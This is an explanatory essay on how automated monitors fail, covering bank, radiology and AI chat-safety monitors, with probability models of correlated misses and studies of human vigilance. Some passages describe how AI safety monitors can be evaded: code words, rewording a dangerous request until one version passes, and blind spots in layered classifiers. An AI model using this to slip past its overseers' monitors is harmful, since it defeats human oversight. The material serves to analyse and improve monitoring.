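# Automated monitors that screen every input: how they fail, how they are overseen and who answers for a miss

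## What it means to screen every input

An automated monitor is software that examines inputs of some kind and marks those that may need action. Banks run monitors on transfers, hospitals on mammograms, online platforms on posts, and AI companies on chat messages and the actions of AI agents. A guard with twenty screens glances at only some of them, mostly the ones where he expects trouble, so he cannot catch a theft on the fourteenth screen while he is watching the third. Software connected to the same cameras scores every frame from every camera, day and night, and raises an alert when a score is high enough. It scores the frames that show the theft, but it can still miss the theft if those scores are too low.

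Twenty screens is a light load by the standards of real control rooms. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) cites a survey of 11 control rooms in which each operator had between 27 and 520 cameras, with up to 175 feeds on display at once. *Searching in CCTV* (Tatler, 2021) summarises guidelines that allow one person at most 16 feeds, or nine if the pictures contain a lot of movement. Nobody can watch 175 feeds, so operators choose which ones to watch. The police operators in Stainer and colleagues' study watched night-clubs closely at night and seldom looked at them in mid-morning. That is sensible, but they would probably miss a mid-morning assault outside a night-club.

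### The terms of measurement

A monitor marks some of the inputs it examines with a flag, and the rest are its cleared items. Whether or not it is flagged, each input is either a real event (a threat, a laundered payment, a tumour) or harmless. In a hypothetical example, a monitor examines 1,000 messages, 20 of which are real threats.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 42 (false alarms) | 60 |
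| Cleared | 2 (misses) | 938 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real events that the monitor flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that mark real events, here 18 of 60, or 30%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are real events, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Detection rate and precision are easy to mix up because both fractions have the same numerator, 18. Someone who received a threat has reason to care about the detection rate, while the person who has to read all 60 flags is mostly affected by the precision.

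Computer scientists call the detection rate "recall", and doctors call it "sensitivity". Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that psychologists usually use "sensitivity" to mean d′, a measure of how well an observer can tell events from non-events, wherever the observer draws the line between them. Precision appears in medical papers as "positive predictive value".

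Most monitors give each input a score and flag those that score above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the company running the monitor in the table raises the threshold, and the flags fall from 60 to 25, of which 15 are real threats. Precision doubles to 60%, but the detection rate drops to 75% because 5 threats now get through instead of 2. Only the threshold has changed, so a detection rate quoted without the false alarms that came with it is weak evidence of how good a monitor is. British regulators address this choice in the *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services*, under which a search engine that matches images by similarity should set the matching to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall".

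In practice the cell for misses is usually blank. Reviewers find false alarms when they read the flags, but a miss is among the 940 cleared items, which nobody may ever open. Wolfe describes the same problem in radiology, where a patient with a missed cancer can leave the clinic without any researcher learning of the error.

The table also leaves out anything that never reached the monitor. Coverage is the share of all relevant activity that does reach it, and a promise to screen every input applies only to that share. If people also threaten each other in an app that isn't connected to the monitor, those threats appear in none of the table's cells.

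### Kinds of monitor

The inputs a monitor is likely to miss depend a good deal on how it scores them. The simplest kind of monitor compares each input with a list of known items. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, describes how platforms can do this with intimate images shared without consent. Software turns a known image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and checks new uploads against a database of hashes. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds very similar images.

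Fixed rules flag whatever meets a written condition, such as a cash transaction above $10,000. Banks can combine many rules and apply stricter ones to some groups of accounts.

Developers build a trained classifier from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, rather than from a written condition. Training adjusts the software until its scores separate the two groups.

Finally, a language model can take a written policy and the text to be checked, and return a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models for this purpose. A developer can change what such a monitor flags by editing the policy, whereas a classifier would need retraining.

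Language models are slow and expensive compared with the other kinds of monitor, so companies often run monitors in layers. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. The classifiers examine everything, but the reasoning model examines only what they pass on, so it never reviews a dangerous message that they miss, however well it would have judged it. Layering therefore partly brings back the guard's problem of deciding where to look.

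### Five places to lose an event

A missed event is a harm that nobody acted on in time. The term is broader than a miss, which occurs when a monitor or a person examines an event and fails to flag it. Missed events also include those that were never examined and those that were flagged but not acted on in time.

1. The event never reaches the monitor. The conversation moves to another app, or the camera does not cover the stairwell.
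2. The monitor scores it too low. The threat arrives in a slang that was absent from the training examples, and its score is no higher than that of small talk.
3. The threshold is too high. The score stands out from those of ordinary messages, but the line for a flag is higher still.
4. A reviewer dismisses it. A reviewer is a person who examines what the monitor flags or clears, and this one takes the threat for a joke.
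5. Nobody acts on the decision. The reviewer agrees that the threat is serious, and the case then waits in a queue over a long weekend.

A monitor can miss a threat because it gives the threat too low a score or because the threshold is set too high. Both appear as misses in the table, and nobody can tell them apart from outside, but they need different repairs. If a threat scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.7, the company can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. If it scored 0.02, along with thousands of greetings and shopping lists, a threshold low enough to catch it would flag those too, so someone has to change the monitor itself.

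The losses at each stage add up. In the first table, the monitor flagged 18 of 20 threats. If 5 more threats travelled by a channel that the monitor does not cover, there were 25 in all. If reviewers then wrongly dismiss 3 of the 18 flagged threats, and 2 of the remaining 15 wait too long for action, only 13 of the 25 threats, or 52%, lead to action in time. The monitor's detection rate of 90% is still correct, but the people under threat would want to know the share of all threats that lead to action in time.

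Human review may cover only some of the content. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) is meant to help platforms and search services decide how much of the content in a matching system people should review. Letting software act on a match without human review removes the risk that a reviewer will wrongly dismiss a real event, but it also removes the chance for a reviewer to catch a false alarm before the software acts on it.

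US bank supervision has an official version of the same chain. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators set common standards, publishes a manual for examiners who check banks' compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on reporting suspected money laundering. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists five linked components: the alert, the handling of alerts, the decision whether to report, the filing of the report, and further monitoring if the activity continues. A breakdown in any one can harm the reporting. Four of the five come after the alert, so monitoring is not mainly a matter of software.

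FFIEC also distinguishes a flag from a detection. A bank normally has 30 days to file a report once it has detected facts that may justify one. This period begins when someone has reviewed the transaction and judged it suspicious, so an unread software flag does not start it, although FFIEC wants the review to take no more than a reasonable time. FFIEC acknowledges in its manual that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction that passes through it.

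### Looking without noticing

A guard who has picked the right screen can still miss something on it. Selective attention leaves much of what is in view unprocessed, within a single picture as well as between pictures. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) explains roughly how this happens. The eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, too short a time to identify everything around it. What a person is looking for steers the selection, so someone searching for red letters will pass over most of the black ones. Each selected object takes a little time to recognise, and if recognition is slow, the viewer gives up and moves to another. All the while he has a rough impression of the entire scene, so he comes away convinced that he saw whatever was there.

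A person, then, can examine a thing by looking straight at it and still not register it as the thing it is. Psychologists speak of inattentional blindness when someone who is attending to a scene fails to detect something unexpected but clearly visible in it. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) applies the term to people who watch security cameras. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* gives the example of a guidewire, the thin wire over which a doctor slides a catheter, left behind in a patient. A radiologist whose attention is on something else can easily miss the wire, though it is obvious to one who is searching for it.

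Radiologists have a scheme that sorts such errors into three types by what the reader's eyes did. Wolfe traces it to work by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody in 1978. In a search error, the only type that is a failure to examine, the reader's eyes never land on the tumour. In a recognition error they land on it, but for less than about half a second. In a decision error the reader studies the tumour at length and still does not report it.

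Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, draw finer distinctions. A driver who changes lanes into a motorcyclist may have seen only a blur at the edge of vision, may have seen something but lacked the confidence to treat it as a motorcycle, or may have seen the motorcycle clearly and then forgotten it during the next few glances around. These failures need different remedies, since better safety clothing might help with the blur but would do little about the forgetting. Nartker and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and psychologists dispute whether anyone can consciously see a thing without noticing it at all, but the answer matters little for monitoring, because the driver failed to respond either way.

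Software that scores every input makes no search errors on the inputs it receives. This is an advantage over the guard, especially because people miss a larger share of rare events than of common ones. The software can still make the equivalent of a decision error by processing the whole of an input and clearing it when it should have flagged it.

### Examining without understanding

A monitor examines an input by running a computation that produces a score. The computation may respond to something other than what the people who installed the monitor care about. Perceptual hashing is the clearest example. As Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains, the technique compares how images look, not what they depict. It can therefore match two similar-looking pictures of different objects, and it will not match two very different pictures of the same object. A newly made abusive image that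 resembles nothing in the database goes through, even if anyone who saw it would recognize what it shows.

Rules also fail because they are applied literally. FFIEC gives the example of a bank that wants to catch structuring, which means splitting up cash to keep each transaction below the $10,000 at which the bank must file a report with the government. The bank's filter responds only to more than $10,000 in cash in one day. A customer who deposits $9,500 a day from Monday to Wednesday never triggers it, even though the filter checks every deposit correctly against the limit. A clerk might have become suspicious by Wednesday, but the filter only makes that comparison.

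The gap is harder to see with classifiers. OpenAI notes that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It is trained only on labelled examples, and it learns whatever features separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. If nearly all the threats in the examples contain swearing, the classifier may learn to score swearing instead, and it will then give a polite threat a low score.

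A language model that is given the policy gets closer, because its inputs at least include the rule it is supposed to apply, and a developer can read its reasoning to see where it went wrong. Whether or not this amounts to understanding, a narrower test is enough for a monitor. Its score should change when the harmful meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording does. A model could pass that test on ordinary English and still clear a harmless-looking phrase that two people agreed last week to use as a code, because nothing in the text would reveal the code to the model or to a human reader.

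People and software do differ in what happens when the same item comes up again. Wolfe and colleagues call the human kind of blindness probabilistic, because an item that one observer misses will be seen by another observer, or at another time. The cash filter, however, will clear the $9,500 every time the customer brings it in.

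## What probability theory says about misses

Suppose a bank clerk and the cash filter each clear 100 of the 1,000 suspicious deposits that come in over a year. The clerk misses hers on afternoons when she is tired or the phone keeps ringing, while the filter's misses are all deposits of $9,500. Both have a miss rate of 10%, but on a second pass the clerk would catch most of hers and the filter would catch none.

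The clerk's misses are random lapses, which might not recur if the same observer saw the same input again. The filter has a blind spot, a kind of input that it misses every time or nearly every time. Most observers probably have some of each, and a miss rate combines the two. Separating them requires a second look and a little algebra.

### Two looks by one observer

Give each real event *i* a number q_i, the chance that the observer misses it on a single pass. The miss rate is the average of these numbers, written E[q]. Now let the observer go through the events twice, remembering nothing of the first pass, so that event *i* slips through both times with probability q_i × q_i. The share of events that slip through twice is then the average of the squares, E[q²]. The variance of q, which measures how much the chances differ from one event to another, equals E[q²] minus the square of E[q].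 Turned round, that gives:

E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

Multiplying the miss rate by itself (10% of 10% is 1%) gives only the first term. This is correct if all the events are equally hard, because the variance is then zero. Otherwise the variance is positive and the result is too low. Here are three ways for an observer to miss 10% of 1,000 events.

| Chance of a miss on one pass | Missed on one pass | Missed on both of two passes | Missed on all of three passes |
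|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every event | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.02 for half the events, 0.18 for the other half | 100 | about 16 | about 3 |
| 1 for 100 events, 0 for the rest | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 16 in the middle row is 500 × 0.02² plus 500 × 0.18², or 0.2 plus 16.2. Of the 100 events missed on the first pass, 90 come from the hard half, so an event missed once has a 16% chance of being missed again, against 10% for an event picked at random from the original 1,000. This is true even though a miss on the first pass doesn't change any individual event's chance of being missed on the second. In the bottom row, an event missed once is certain to be missed again.

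A fixed program such as the cash filter belongs in the bottom row. A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different verdicts on the same text, so its q may lie between 0 and 1. Running a fixed monitor twice is pointless unless something changes between the runs. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), mentions an experiment in which Ammann and Knight retried failed programs on a slightly altered input. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Similarly, a message could be reworded and scored again, which might help if the monitor misses a particular phrase but probably not if it misses a whole subject.

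### Two different observers

The mathematics comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and a majority vote decides the output. People hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked what happens if some inputs are harder than others. They considered all the programmers who could have done the job and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x, so θ corresponds to q. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of θ², which is again the squared mean plus the variance. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically all inputs, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

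Two teams that never communicate can still produce programs whose failures are correlated. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but both are tossed under the same condition, just as two programs receive the same input.

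The gap can be much larger than that. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five of them should bring the failure rate below one in a billion. If inputs vary in difficulty as much as Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable to expect, reaching that rate takes 17 versions.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, so that what is hard for one need not be hard for the other. Each observer, A and B, now has its own chance of missing each event, and the share that both miss is:

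E[q_A × q_B] = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

The covariance is positive if the events that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If each event is as hard for A as it is for B, the covariance equals the variance.

The person in the middle row of the table misses 2% of the 500 events she finds easy and 18% of the 500 she finds hard. If she works with a monitor that always misses the same 100 events and catches the rest, the number they both miss depends on which events those 100 are. If 50 are easy for her and 50 are hard, the pair misses 10, as multiplication would predict. If all 100 are easy for her, the pair misses 2. If all 100 are hard for her, the pair misses 18, slightly more than the 16 she would miss by going through everything twice on her own.

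So the monitor with the lowest miss rate isn't always the best one to pair with a person. A monitor that always missed 200 of the events the person finds easy would have twice the miss rate, but the pair would miss only 4. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, apply the same formula to software that marks suspicious places on mammograms for a human reader. They point out that an algorithm especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it were much worse at most others.

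A negative covariance would be ideal because the pair would then do better than two independent observers. Littlewood and colleagues think it is possible in theory but doubt that anyone can currently justify assuming it in a real application. Littlewood and Miller computed correlations from two sets of experimental data and found one positive and one negative, but the review calls the negative case rather contrived.

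Experiments on software support the pessimistic part of the theory, but not the conclusion that a second version is useless. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a missile-launch program, written by students at two universities, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but the average trio with a majority vote was still about ten times as reliable as the average single version. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 versions written by AI agents. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting in groups of three cut the mean number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. If failures had been independent, voting would have cut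 it to below one.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Two monitors that apply the same written policy could similarly fail together where that policy is ambiguous. Monitors can also share other sources of error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often agree even when both are wrong, which limits what a second model can add. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which two supposedly separate checks on a satellite catalogue imported the same table of constants. The checks could not disagree about a status code, whatever the input, so their agreement on it was no evidence that either was right.

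The chance of a miss also depends on how the operator combines the flags. Suppose three monitors each miss an event with probability 0.6, independently. If one flag is enough, the event escapes with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If the operator requires two flags out of three, it escapes about 65% of the time, more often than with a single monitor. Eckhardt and Lee show that on any input where more than half the population fails, enlarging a majority vote makes failure more likely. Acting on any single flag avoids this, but the operator then has to handle false alarms from all three monitors.

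All these formulas assume that, for any given event, whether A misses it has no influence on whether B does. That is reasonable for two monitors running side by side, but less so for a person who sees the monitor's output. Strigini and colleagues doubt that a radiologist judges a spot in the same way whether she found it herself or the software marked it for her. They therefore fall back on a formula that assumes less:

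P(reader misses) = P(misses if flagged) × P(flagged) + P(misses if cleared) × P(cleared)

Say the software flags 90% of tumours, and the reader misses 5% of the flagged ones and 40% of the cleared ones. She misses 8.5% overall. If she came to rely on the software and missed 70% of the tumours it cleared, she would miss 11.5%. A reader who misses 10% when working alone would then do worse with the software than without it, even though its detection rate had not changed.

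### Sensitivity and criterion

So far we have taken q as given. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, offers an explanation of where it comes from. Each input produces some amount of evidence, such as a monitor's score or a radiologist's sense that something looks wrong. The amounts vary around a low average for harmless inputs and a higher average for real events. In the simplest version, the two sets of amounts follow bell curves of equal width, and the curves overlap.

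Two numbers then settle everything. Sensitivity, the d′ that Wolfe distinguishes from the doctors' "sensitivity", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence above which the observer responds, and for a monitor it is simply the threshold. Anyone who knows the detection rate and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags) can work out d′:

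d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A monitor that detects 90% of events and flags 10% of harmless inputs has a d′ of about 2.6. If its operator can't handle so many false alarms and raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless inputs, d′ stays the same but the detection rate drops to about 30%. Detecting 90% of events at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a d′ of about 4.4, which the operator can't reach by adjusting the threshold.

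Where the criterion ought to be depends on how rare real events are and on what the two kinds of error cost. To keep the total cost as low as possible, an observer should flag an input only if its evidence is at least k times as likely to come from a real event as from a harmless one, where

k = (harmless inputs per real event) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If events become ten times rarer and the costs stay the same, k goes up tenfold and the observer should let more events through. A person who starts missing more events as they become rarer may therefore see them as well as before but need more evidence before reporting them.

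The two bell curves do not account for blind spots, however. Two monitors could both detect 90% of events at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and both would appear to have a d′ of 4.4. The first fits the theory, and the events it misses score a little below the threshold. The second gives nine events in ten a very high score and scores the tenth like a harmless input. If their operators lower the thresholds until the monitors flag 1% of harmless inputs, the first monitor detects 98% of events and the second still only about 90%. The second operator gets ten times as many false alarms and detects almost no additional events.

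### Ten million conversations a day

A chat service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor detects 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Cleared | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

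The monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of about ten million harmless conversations, which is roughly 10,000, and correctly flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 90 in 10,090, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 flags in 100 are false alarms. At two minutes a flag, reading one day's flags would take 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. They would find 90 dangerous conversations but not the other 10, which the monitor did not flag.

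People tend to overlook the base rate when they estimate probabilities intuitively, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

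He then considers software that detects break-ins on a small computer network. He assumes a million log records and two break-ins a day, with each break-in affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to a break-in. If the software flags all of those and only 1 in 100,000 of the harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the detection rate falls to 70%, 58% of alarms are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. When break-ins are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

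The chat service is in the same position. If its monitor caught all 100 dangerous conversations, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of its current level. With the detection rate held at 90%, that would require raising d′ from 4.4 to about 5.6. Even a precision of 50% may not be enough. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but he took studies of plant control rooms to suggest that most operators would no longer trust a device if half its alarms were false.

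The present threshold may still be reasonable. On the bell-curve model, it minimizes the expected harm for an operator who thinks a miss is about 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible if a miss can mean a death and a false alarm means two minutes of reading.

The operator could also send the flags to a second monitor and show reviewers only what both have flagged. If the second monitor flags 90% of the dangerous conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers get 81 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones. Precision is then 45%, but misses rise from 10 to 19. The 1% is probably too low, though, because false alarms, like misses, are correlated between monitors. The harmless conversations that reach the second monitor are the ones the first has already flagged, such as crime fiction and questions from worried parents. If the second monitor flags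 20% of those, reviewers get about 2,000 false alarms and precision falls below 4%.

By comparison, only 10 of the roughly 10 million cleared conversations are dangerous, or one in a million. That low rate is almost worthless as a sign of quality, because even if the monitor flagged nothing, 99.999% of the conversations it cleared would be harmless. The low rate also means that a reviewer who picked cleared conversations at random would have to read about a million of them to find one miss.

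### Where the models stop

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs are drawn separately from a distribution that doesn't change, but conversations don't fit that assumption. If the 100 dangerous conversations each day come from 100 strangers, the monitor will miss about 10 a day, give or take a few. If each day's 100 come from one group that uses the same code word, and the monitor fails to recognise one code word in ten, it will miss none on most days and all 100 on about one day in ten. The average is 10 a day either way, but in the second case a fortnight without a miss doesn't rule out 100 misses the next day.

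People also choose what they send. Someone who rewords a dangerous request ten times, with a 10% chance of a miss each time, has a 65% chance of getting at least one version past the monitor. An operator who looks at the whole account would almost certainly see a flag, since the chance that all ten versions get through without one is one in ten billion. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Once the sender finds a type of wording the monitor misses, he can use it for every request, and a miss rate measured on last month's conversations no longer applies. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about software in general, that a program's reliability is specific to its environment and doesn't carry over to another.

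The software results are also averages over all the programs somebody could have written, whereas an operator has one monitor. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

Nobody knows q_i. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a developer would need many independently written programs to estimate it for one input, and no ordinary project has them. For a human observer, the estimate would require many readings of the same case by someone who had forgotten all the earlier ones. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between two versions rather than assume a particular level.

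Measuring the covariance does not require the individual q's. An evaluator can show two observers the same set of known events and count how many each misses and how many both miss. If each misses 100 in 1,000 and both miss 60, the covariance is large, whatever the reason. Known events are hard to get, because somebody must have detected or invented each one. The set will therefore leave out any kind of event that every observer has always missed, even though both observers miss every event of that kind.

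## Experiments on people who watch for rare events

Because known events are scarce, psychologists create their own. They hide a letter, a weapon or a tumour in a display, ask someone to look for it, and count the misses. They also control how often the target appears and how long the person has to keep looking, so they can work out which conditions produce misses. The method's weakness is that participants usually know a miss will harm nobody.

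### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators began to detect fewer submarines about 30 minutes into a shift, and fewer aircraft after about 45. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a laboratory experiment that simulated the job. Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and responded whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for work that requires constant vigilance. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement, and it still affects working rules. Airport baggage screeners, for example, get a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

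Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four came from real workplaces. They then looked for the decrement in the work of 360 specialists who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The share of cancers that a reader detected did not fall over 200 women in a row, which is more than two hours' work for most readers. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because readers raised fewer false alarms. Readers also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. The drop in recalls probably did not happen because the easy cases came last, since in one arm of the trial two readers went through each batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

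A reader whose recalls fall while her detection rate holds steady may be requiring more evidence before she recalls anyone. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest it could also account for the results of an earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women. In that study, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases of a session, and the number of cancers found fell by about 5%.

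The English result and Mackworth's could both be right, because the tasks differed. Wolfe points out that observers in vigilance experiments look for signals that soon disappear, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The English readers also set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. Someone who watches live camera feeds has neither advantage, so Mackworth's clock test is probably the better guide to that job.

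Accuracy can still fall during very long shifts, even when the images stay in view. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a comparison of preliminary and final readings by ten trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies occurred in 2% of the reports from the last two hours and 1% of the earlier ones.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are rested. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for letters, weapons, skin lesions and road hazards.

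How well people detect a target depends on how often that kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a game who looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Targets this rare also occur in mammography, where one marker of possible cancer, a distortion in the structure of the tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. A person's misses can therefore cluster on one kind of event, much as a monitor's do.

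The effect would go unnoticed in a hospital unless someone planted cases there, so for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms with fictitious names to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. Each case went to one radiologist, and the extra cancers raised the base rate only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

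| | Cancers missed | Normal cases wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Study session, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

The rise in misses is too large to be chance, although the difference in false alarms could be. The two readings differed in setting as well as base rate, since one took place in a clinic with apparently real patients and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, so it is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. They could not have completely separated setting from base rate, because radiologists in a clinic would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with a 1% base rate would mean reading thousands of normal mammograms. The 30% miss rate also does not show how many cancers the hospital normally misses, because Evans and colleagues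 chose cases of varied difficulty and included some cancers that an earlier reader had missed.

### Three causes of a miss

Experiments suggest that people raise their criterion when events are rare, without being told to. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low base rate of 1% to 30% and a medium one of 40% to 60%. Observers' criteria were stricter at the low rate by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity differed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

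The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that people were right to report nothing, so they learn to expect nothing. Few screeners get such prompt feedback at work, and Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for them. The 1.8 estimate may also be high because fewer than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data, and because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely explanation for those larger shifts, and they expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

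A stricter criterion does not seem to fully explain why radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the study session. The detection and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the study session and about 1.4 in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, the clinic's radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers, not 30%. This calculation is rough because it uses pooled figures, one of which is uncertain, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) also interprets the data as showing lower sensitivity in the clinic.

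People who expect to find nothing also stop looking sooner. In the 2005 experiment, they were much quicker to declare a picture empty when only 1% of pictures contained a tool. A reader who never looks at the tumour has no evidence of it to weigh, so ending a search too soon can lower d′ even if she recognises tumours as well as before. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists never look at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they miss. Showing searchers which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at did not help in that study. Practice may not help much either. In an experiment described by Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, practice made people much better at recognising a threat once they looked at it, but no more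 likely to look at it. Early stopping may matter less when the display moves, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses there to a different threshold.

Mind-wandering is a third cause and is harder to measure, because someone can keep their eyes on a display while thinking about something else. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied pilots who had to monitor instruments in a flight simulator. In the title of their 2015 paper, they attribute the failures to "diligence, distraction, and daydreaming". Diligence can cause failures because a pilot who attends closely to one part of the job can overlook another, so telling such a pilot to concentrate harder might make things worse.

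### The gorilla

Diligence probably also explains the result of the most famous experiment on inattentional blindness. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a film of two teams and count one team's basketball passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene. About half the viewers did not notice.

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested whether trained observers miss unexpected objects during a familiar task. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be early cancers. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla many times larger than a typical nodule. Twenty of the radiologists failed to report it, although eye tracking showed that most of the 20 had looked straight at it.

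A low base rate can't fully explain why radiologists miss the gorilla. A radiologist who expects few nodules is still looking for them, and can lower her criterion for them if told to, but she has no criterion for gorillas. Missing the gorilla doesn't make her a bad reader of lung scans, either. The same narrow attention that hid it presumably helps her find small nodules in a very large number of images, though it becomes dangerous when the unexpected object is a guidewire accidentally left in the patient.

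### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that Wolfe and colleagues tried, such as forcing people to respond more slowly or having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when they inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms.

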